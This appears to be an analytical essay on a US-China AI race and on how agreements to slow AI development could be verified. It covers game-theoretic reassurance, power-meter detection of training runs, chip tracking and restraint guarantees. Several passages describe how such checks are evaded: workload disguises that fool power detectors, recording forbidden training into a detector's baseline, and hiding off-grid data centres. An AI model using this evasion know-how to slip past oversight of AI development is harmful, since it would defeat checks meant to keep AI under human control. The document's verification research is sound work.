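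Trump may have described China's wishes in two different ways. Before the September summit, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). On 26 September he said that "they want to stop our progress" because the United States was so far ahead, but it isn't clear whether "they" meant the Chinese or his critics at home.

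In Beijing, the foreign ministry called Amodei's essay "fearmongering", and Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, called it a "Cold War script". Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found more varied opinions. Many Chinese specialists doubted Amodei's motives or thought the plan impractical, which is different from rejecting a slowdown. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy said in conversation that they were increasingly worried and interested in slowing down as one response. Sheehan and Zhuang think the official reaction was harsh mainly because the essay attacked the Party, which they expect will always respond to an attack before it considers the proposal that comes with it.

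Amodei's proposal also included tighter controls on chip exports to China and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. In the basic game, both sides gain from mutual restraint, but his plan would have kept China behind while the United States slowed down by no more than its lead. Even a Chinese government that badly wanted a mutual pause could reasonably have turned it down, so the response is weak evidence about how China would treat an offer of equal restraint.

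Some Chinese commentators think no such offer will come. "No company will actually slow down", the telecommunications analyst Ma Jihua told Global Times in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published on 16 September. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Ma was describing the Americans as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Global Times chooses experts who support its line, so his view is little evidence of how widespread the opinion is. But ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also from September, describes similar suspicion among Chinese engineers, the group in closest contact with American AI researchers. Until recently, many of these engineers had assumed that they shared the Americans' ideals.

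### Whether the race is partly talk

Some researchers think that American companies helped to create the race by talking about it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, traces the idea of a race from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". The companies wanted government contracts and lighter regulation, and the threat from China was a useful argument for both. Transformer argues that the companies also misrepresented China's aims.

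Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, adds a psychological version of the argument in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, published in December 2026. If Americans treat any Chinese strength as a reason to race, no lead will ever be enough. People in Washington told Qian that the United States should extend its lead so that it could feel comfortable slowing down, but none could say how large the lead would have to be. Qian points out that one widely used index has consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep finding signs that China is catching up, such as its electricity supply or its returning scientists. However, of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

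But a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true. The 2017 plan was a real Chinese policy, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have ambitions of their own. Sheehan, who doubts many American claims about China, still told Thompson that "the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real". The size of the gap between the best American and Chinese models is also disputed. Global Times cites the Stanford AI Index, which put it at only 2.7%.

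Even exaggerated talk can have effects, though. Chinese engineers read American newspapers and blogs, and ChinaTalk finds that many of them now think hostility to China is all that drives American AI companies. In a blog post of 13 September, Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, compared Anthropic having the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies, and gave this as a reason for working at DeepSeek. American rhetoric about winning had persuaded a Chinese researcher to help China race, which is how a spiral works in Jervis's account.

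### What each side thinks the other believes

ChinaTalk also has the best evidence on second-order beliefs. Political analysts in Beijing tend to explain American policy through company accounts and opinion polls, and to suspect a coordinated plot against China. They have trouble believing that Americans are sincere. One of the author's Chinese acquaintances, who had worked around AI for years, was baffled to hear that Amodei thinks democracies should be ahead in a very powerful technology, and asked whether that was all.

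An analyst who thinks American fear of China is a pretext will underestimate that fear, much as Acheson and Connally underestimated Soviet fear in 1949. This mistake could lead Chinese officials to take steps that they consider harmless but that alarm Washington. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered in the autumn whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up until they could "also feel the risks". He also spoke of the need for balance, but an American who already expected China to race would probably remember only the part about speeding up.

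There is much less evidence of what Americans think Beijing believes about them. The syllogism Thompson heard includes the claim that China won't slow down but no reason for it, and the argument's soundness depends on the reason. If China will race because it wants to dominate, it is a committed aggressor and the argument is sound. If it will race because it expects the United States to, an American pause that China could see might change its choice. Few people who use the argument seem to ask which is true.

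Chinese pessimism can also be explained without a false belief. A Chinese official who heard Trump's remarks of 26 September had good reason to expect the United States to race. If that official was a security-seeker, this expectation alone could justify racing, as it would in any stag hunt.

The two governments may still be making the mistake described in the last section, in which each fears losing control of AI but thinks the other does not. Li Yong, a trade researcher quoted by Global Times in September, called American warnings about runaway AI a "packaged narrative" that protects investors. Qian and others quoted by Thompson think Chinese scientists expect human-level AI to arrive slowly, through robots learning from the physical world, so a sudden loss of control may seem remote to them. The *Qiushi* essay, by contrast, discusses an intelligence explosion as a real possibility, and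 it may have changed some American minds.

The opinion surveys by Kertzer and colleagues and by Bell and Quek don't settle what the rivals in AI believe about each other. Neither survey was about AI, and the public may view a rival differently than ministers do.

### How much words are worth

A committed aggressor would also speak of keeping AI under human control, since every player in a game of this kind wants the other to hold back. Suppose an American official sees a 30% chance that China's leaders are committed aggressors, and thinks aggressors would make such speeches 80% of the time and security-seekers 90% of the time. Hearing the speeches should reduce the estimate only to about 28%. Seeing an action that aggressors would take 20% of the time and security-seekers 90% of the time would instead reduce it to about 9%.

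A statement is better evidence of belief when the speaker has some reason not to make it. Trump's refusal in September to slow down was not an attempt to lull China, though with elections due on 3 November he may have been speaking mainly to Americans. The *Qiushi* essay first appeared in Chinese, in a journal for Party officials. A government that only wanted to calm foreigners would have little reason to tell its own officials that AI might threaten human survival. This is only modest evidence that the essay was sincere, because its author could expect foreign analysts to translate it.

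The two governments have so far conceded little in their agreements. In September they set up a dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that analysts expect Beijing to respond to further restrictions with its own. A Chinese official judging American intentions would probably give the rules more weight than the promise of joint guardrails.

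### The companies

American AI companies are rivals too, and in 2026 their leaders began to say they would like to slow down together. Sheehan and Zhuang date the change to June and July, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies said safety might require it. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that on 29 September the White House announced a voluntary safety commitment by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia.

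On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal. According to The Next Web, they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. A security-seeker would have that preference, but they gave up nothing by stating it.

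Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate and published Anthropic's own figures, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A company that meant to keep its promise would have good reason to object to such a measure, because a limit that is easy to game restrains only honest companies, but a company that wanted no limit could raise the same objection. Publishing the figures is slight evidence of Anthropic's good faith, since a company that was only stalling would have less reason to reveal them to a rival.

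Companies outside these talks also affect what those inside can safely promise. China alone has nearly 1,000 large language models, by one count in The Korea Times. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, wrote that holding back would be pointless because other companies' models would keep improving and end his career anyway. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic trusted each other, that reason for not holding back would remain.

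## Verification and reassurance

A rival can learn more from an inspection than from speeches about keeping AI under human control, because a government that is secretly building can make a speech more easily than it can pass an inspection.

### What an inspection has to achieve

Suppose, for illustration, that two governments have promised not to build a weapon. Each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other is a committed aggressor with a secret programme. This is above the 20% trust threshold of the basic game, so both would arm. Inspectors then visit. They find a secret programme 60% of the time when one exists, and they wrongly flag an honest country 10% of the time.

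If 30 of 100 rivals have a secret weapons programme, and inspectors catch 18 of them but wrongly flag 7 of the 70 honest countries, then 12 cheats and 63 honest countries get a clean result. A clean result therefore lowers the probability that a rival has a secret programme from 30% to 16%. Of the 25 alarms, 7 are false, so an alarm raises that probability to 72%.

At 16%, restraint is possible again, even though these inspectors miss two cheats in five. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an AI agreement could work while being far from perfect. Here a catch rate of 48% would be just enough. The risk-averse state of the basic game, with its threshold of 3.6%, would need inspectors who caught 92% of cheats. It could ask for repeat visits instead, but it would need four clean results in a row, and an honest rival has a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in four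 visits. Repeat visits also help only if a programme that escaped the inspectors once is no more likely than average to escape them again.

After an alarm, one clean visit only lowers doubt about the rival's honesty from 72% to 53%, and it takes three to bring it below 20%. A government that armed at the first alarm would start a race with an honest rival 7 times in 100. A treaty therefore needs follow-up visits, and enough time for them, before anyone retaliates.

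### Each side has to know what the other saw

If state A checks state B with its own satellites, finds nothing and tells nobody, its estimate of the chance that B has a secret programme falls from 30% to 16%. But B does not know that A looked, so it still thinks A's estimate is 30%. B therefore expects A to arm out of fear, and arms too. A can work this out, so it also arms, even though it now thinks B probably has no secret programme.

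Inspections can fail to reassure two rivals if neither knows what the other's inspectors found. Suppose A and B inspect each other and each privately gets a clean result. A now believes there is a 16% chance that B is an aggressor. But there was also a 10% chance that B's inspectors wrongly flagged A, in which case a peaceful B would arm. Adding 10% of the remaining 84% brings the chance that B arms to about 24%, which is above the threshold, so A arms. B reasons the same way and arms too, although both countries passed inspection. If each knew the other's result, the figure would go back to 16%.

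B has little reason to believe A's own report that it passed, because a government that planned to arm would say the same thing. It would be better for a joint inspectorate to announce both results to both sides at once, or for both sides to read the same instruments. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's finding that public misreadings do less lasting harm than private ones also suggests this.

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the University of Oxford, distinguish unilateral methods, such as satellite images and intelligence work, from cooperative ones, in which a state helps to demonstrate its own compliance. They value unilateral methods mainly as a check on whether a rival's declarations are complete. Such methods can reassure the government that uses them, but their effect on an arms race is limited because the rival may never learn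 that this government has been reassured.

### What can be checked in AI

Most proposals focus on computing power because chips, unlike algorithms and data, are physical objects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, look at projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's declared work follows the rules and that the country is doing no undeclared work.

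Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 how far states could verify different kinds of agreement:

| Example of an agreement | If states had begun in 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Maybe |
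| Regulating what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

A pause in building superintelligence would belong in the fourth row. The models of an AI race are about this kind of agreement, and states could not have verified a pause when the report came out.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of checking compliance, which they call layers. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, either taps on the network connecting them or sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. A full version of any layer could verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all of them. In 2025 they expected that a determined state could get round the chip and device layers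 until research and engineering had progressed substantially.

Power sensors have advanced the most since then. When thousands of chips train a model together, they all calculate, then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Answering users' requests (inference) produces no such regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a method that tracks this cycle as it drifts, using a meter that the operator does not control. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Of the eight disguises they tested, the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each cycle to an extreme degree. It hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87% of runs,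 with a 0.1% false-alarm rate. In small tests, training an equally good model with this disguise also took two to four times as much computation.

These figures come from simulated data centres. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured real hardware, recording 23.4 hours of current to AI chips with a sensor around the supply cable. The detector learns what the permitted work looks like and flags anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches of forbidden training, including five kinds of disguised training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips and a detector on each would have about 27,000 false alarms a day, so inspectors would have to wait until many detectors raised alarms together. The method also requires the operator to record only permitted work at the start.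 If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can accept training as normal and later miss it without any sign of a fault.

As late as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. It also noted that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The two papers from the autumn begin to fill the gap, though Kimpson and colleagues concede that other work with a similar rhythm would set off their meter.

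### Finding what nobody declared

Meters provide information only about data centres that the inspectors know about. Suppose again that a government starts with a 30% doubt, and that every known data centre has a meter and a cheating rival would use the best disguise. The table shows how much doubt remains after a day without an alarm, based on the simulated error rates.

| Chance that a secret run would be at an unknown site | Doubt left after a clean day |
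|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 13% |
| 50% | 19.5% |
| 75% | 25% |

A perfect meter would lower the 19.5% only to about 18%. Past a certain point, a government learns more by looking for hidden sites than by improving its instruments.

The search is hard. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the research group Epoch AI has located data centres holding about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes about 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government should be able to find more. Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly because the cooling equipment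 is visible. A hundred thousand missing chips would fill about ten sites of that size.

Electricity records could help to find hidden AI development sites. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state might power such a site without using its public grid.

New chips are easier to track than old ones. Only three companies make the specialised memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and in the worst case governments could stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that an agreement would fail first at finding chips that are already hidden.

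Insiders may know about sites that satellites miss, and they were the West's main source on the Soviet biological weapons programme. Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready soonest, because they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that human sources could be ready in under a year. How well these methods work depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

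*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also suggests sting operations, in which agents pretend to recruit researchers for a secret project. This could backfire between rival states. If a researcher reported the offer to their own government, that government might believe the project was real, much as Soviet officials may have believed the FBI's false messages about germ weapons.

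### What exists so far

Engineers are now building parts of such a system. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (August 2026), published by Amodo, a hardware company that works on these tools, describes a pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips that would record network traffic and recompute declared work to see whether it matches. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its results, including the failures. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, still at the design stage, that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator would later have to show that the declared work fits the fingerprints.

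Governments have done less. In July, employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In August, IFP, an American think tank, recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues 2026), a joint paper published in November by American, Chinese and European specialists, found that verification methods vary in maturity and need more testing. The paper is at least a sign that specialists from both countries can discuss how to check on each other.

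The presidents' own agreements have no checks so far. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how that promise will work, and Harack and colleagues find verification hardest for weapons. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the channel for reporting AI incidents was not yet working in mid-November. The two governments also planned to discuss sharing ways of testing advanced models, which would help inspectors later because both sides would need to agree on what a test result means.

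### Checking actions and knowing intentions

Inspectors can verify that a data centre is not training a forbidden model, but they cannot verify what a government will want in five years. Uncertainty about its intentions matters less if an agreement keeps every country from gaining a decisive lead, because no country then has a great advantage to abuse. If one country pulls ahead anyway, its rivals have to guess what it will do with its lead.

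In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a United States that is close to an AI advantage large enough to threaten the survival of other states, which they call "trampling" them. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them, so that they do not start a preventive war. What they call restraint does not require the United States to slow down, so it is not restraint in the sense of the basic game.

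One way is to send a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for a government that did not mean it. They distinguish four kinds:

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Loss of reputation after a public pledge |
| Sunk | At once, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Upkeep of a base abroad |
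| Reducible | At once, but it gets the cost back if it keeps its word | Assets held by a third party |

Their model shows why some of these fail. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 2, and an aggressive American government would gain 10 by trampling its rivals. A peaceful government would pay up to 2 to prevent the war. An aggressive one would pay up to 12, because it would avoid the war and also get the 10. An aggressor would therefore match any sunk or instalment cost that a peaceful government was willing to bear, and the rival would learn nothing. (In Kydd's model of reassurance, a first step of the right size does expose aggressors, but the size has to grow with what they hope to gain later.)

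A public pledge carries no penalty for a peaceful government, since it keeps its word. An aggressive government would also keep its word if the penalty for breaking it were at least 10. The rival could then rely on the pledge without knowing which kind of government it faced.

It is difficult to find a penalty large enough to stop a state from breaking its promise, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. A state that dominated the world would have little reason to care what other governments thought of it, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival. If AI made the United States vastly richer, losing a deposit that looks enormous today could become trivial.

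One proposal is to keep a large number of American AI chips as a deposit in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The deposit would never have to be returned, so there would be no date after which cheating was safe. The United States might still try to take the chips back by force, but it would then have to attack the host and its own rival at the same time.

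The type-shift problem is that a government's character can change. An election can bring in different leaders, and the same leaders may want more once dominance is within reach. If *p* is the chance that a peaceful government turns aggressive before it gains its advantage, *c* the rival's cost of a preventive war and *V* its loss from being trampled, Patell and Guest show that the rival prefers war when

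*p* > *c* / *V*

With *c* at 2 and *V* at 10, the limit is 20%. If a peaceful government had a 5% chance of turning aggressive each year, the probability that it had done so would pass that limit in the fifth year.

However, their derivation assumes that the newly aggressive government would trample its rival. A penalty larger than the gains from trampling would deter that government too. A change of character is therefore dangerous in their model only if the penalty is too small or the new leaders value dominance more than the old aggressors would have, so a big enough penalty would solve both problems.

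A state could make trampling impossible instead of attaching a penalty to it, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacked the most threatening abilities, or AI that would refuse to help trample another country even if its operator asked. Developers do not yet know how to make AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to confirm that the known systems had these limits and that no unknown systems existed, which brings back the problem of hidden data centres. Even an AI with such limits might invent a weapon that worked without the AI, or help build a successor that had no limits.

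The paper also describes more speculative guarantees, such as weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have a reason to learn how to fool the sensors. A simpler rule, such as a missile that shuts down if it enters a particular country's airspace, would be harder to cheat because the missile only has to determine its own location.

Verification and reassurance may not have to be perfect. Rivals may doubt that such a large advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that the United States would use it to trample them. If a rival thought each of these was 50% likely, given the ones before, the chance of being trampled would be 12.5%, below the 20% limit in the example. If it raised the last estimate to 90%, the chance would be 22.5%, above the limit. Modest measures might keep the chance below it. Patell and Guest suggest requiring the president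 to consult Congress before a first strike, tightening the rules on covert action, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. They also warn that special rules for AI weapons could alarm rival governments by suggesting that such weapons were close.

### Inspection and spying

A common objection to inspections is that inspectors also act as spies. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections that are open enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a state's defences. A government considering a preventive attack could use a full register of data centres as a list of targets.

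Katzke and Futerman reply that the dangers of superintelligence are so great that states should accept the loss of some secrets. They also think a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary commercial AI, and that governments could keep it away from military computers. They acknowledge that this is easier to believe if the project needs one enormous site than if it can use many ordinary data centres.

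With cryptography, one side can also, in principle, run an agreed program on its secret data and prove to the other that the result is genuine, without showing the data. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration of this by the non-profit OpenMined, the British government's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. Some of the newest AI chips already support it through a feature called confidential computing, but Harack thinks it would be foolhardy to rely on current versions against a determined effort by the United States or China. In the stronger design in Harack and colleagues' report, both governments would build and guard a neutral data centre, where agreed programs would compare fingerprints of each side's work with the original data. Nobody has built one. A power meter reveals much less than inspecting the data would, which is one reason it may be easier to agree on.

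### Progress that leaves no trace

Better algorithms let a smaller data centre do the same job. Suppose a forbidden training run now needs an 80-megawatt site. If better algorithms halve the required computing power each year, and chips do 1.6 times as much work per watt each year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates, the same run would fall below the satellites' 10-megawatt detection limit within two years. The research behind these algorithms is even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that it needs relatively few chips, so there is less to find than in past searches for secret weapons programmes.

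Harack and colleagues deliberately assumed fast algorithmic progress and training spread over many small sites, and still concluded that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years. Their conclusion is compatible with Koopmanschap and Barten's only if governments bring nearly all AI chips under control before small hidden stocks become dangerous. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt the development of superintelligence by restricting dangerous research as well as the scale of training. Enforcing the research restrictions would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers.

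### When one side knows more

Better information could also make a race worse, as it does for close rivals in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager. But inspectors can avoid revealing who is ahead by reporting only whether a data centre broke the rules, and not how good its models are. It would be harder to count each side's chips without revealing who has the larger capacity.

Uneven inspection is a problem even for two peaceful states, because peace requires trust on both sides. If only A can inspect, B's doubt stays at 30% and both arm. Inspections therefore have to work about equally well in both directions. Whistleblowing is probably uneven, since American AI employees can criticise their companies in public more safely than Chinese employees can criticise a state programme. A scheme that relied mainly on insiders might reassure Beijing more than Washington. Power meters would reassure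 both sides more equally, provided each could examine the ones in the other's data centres.
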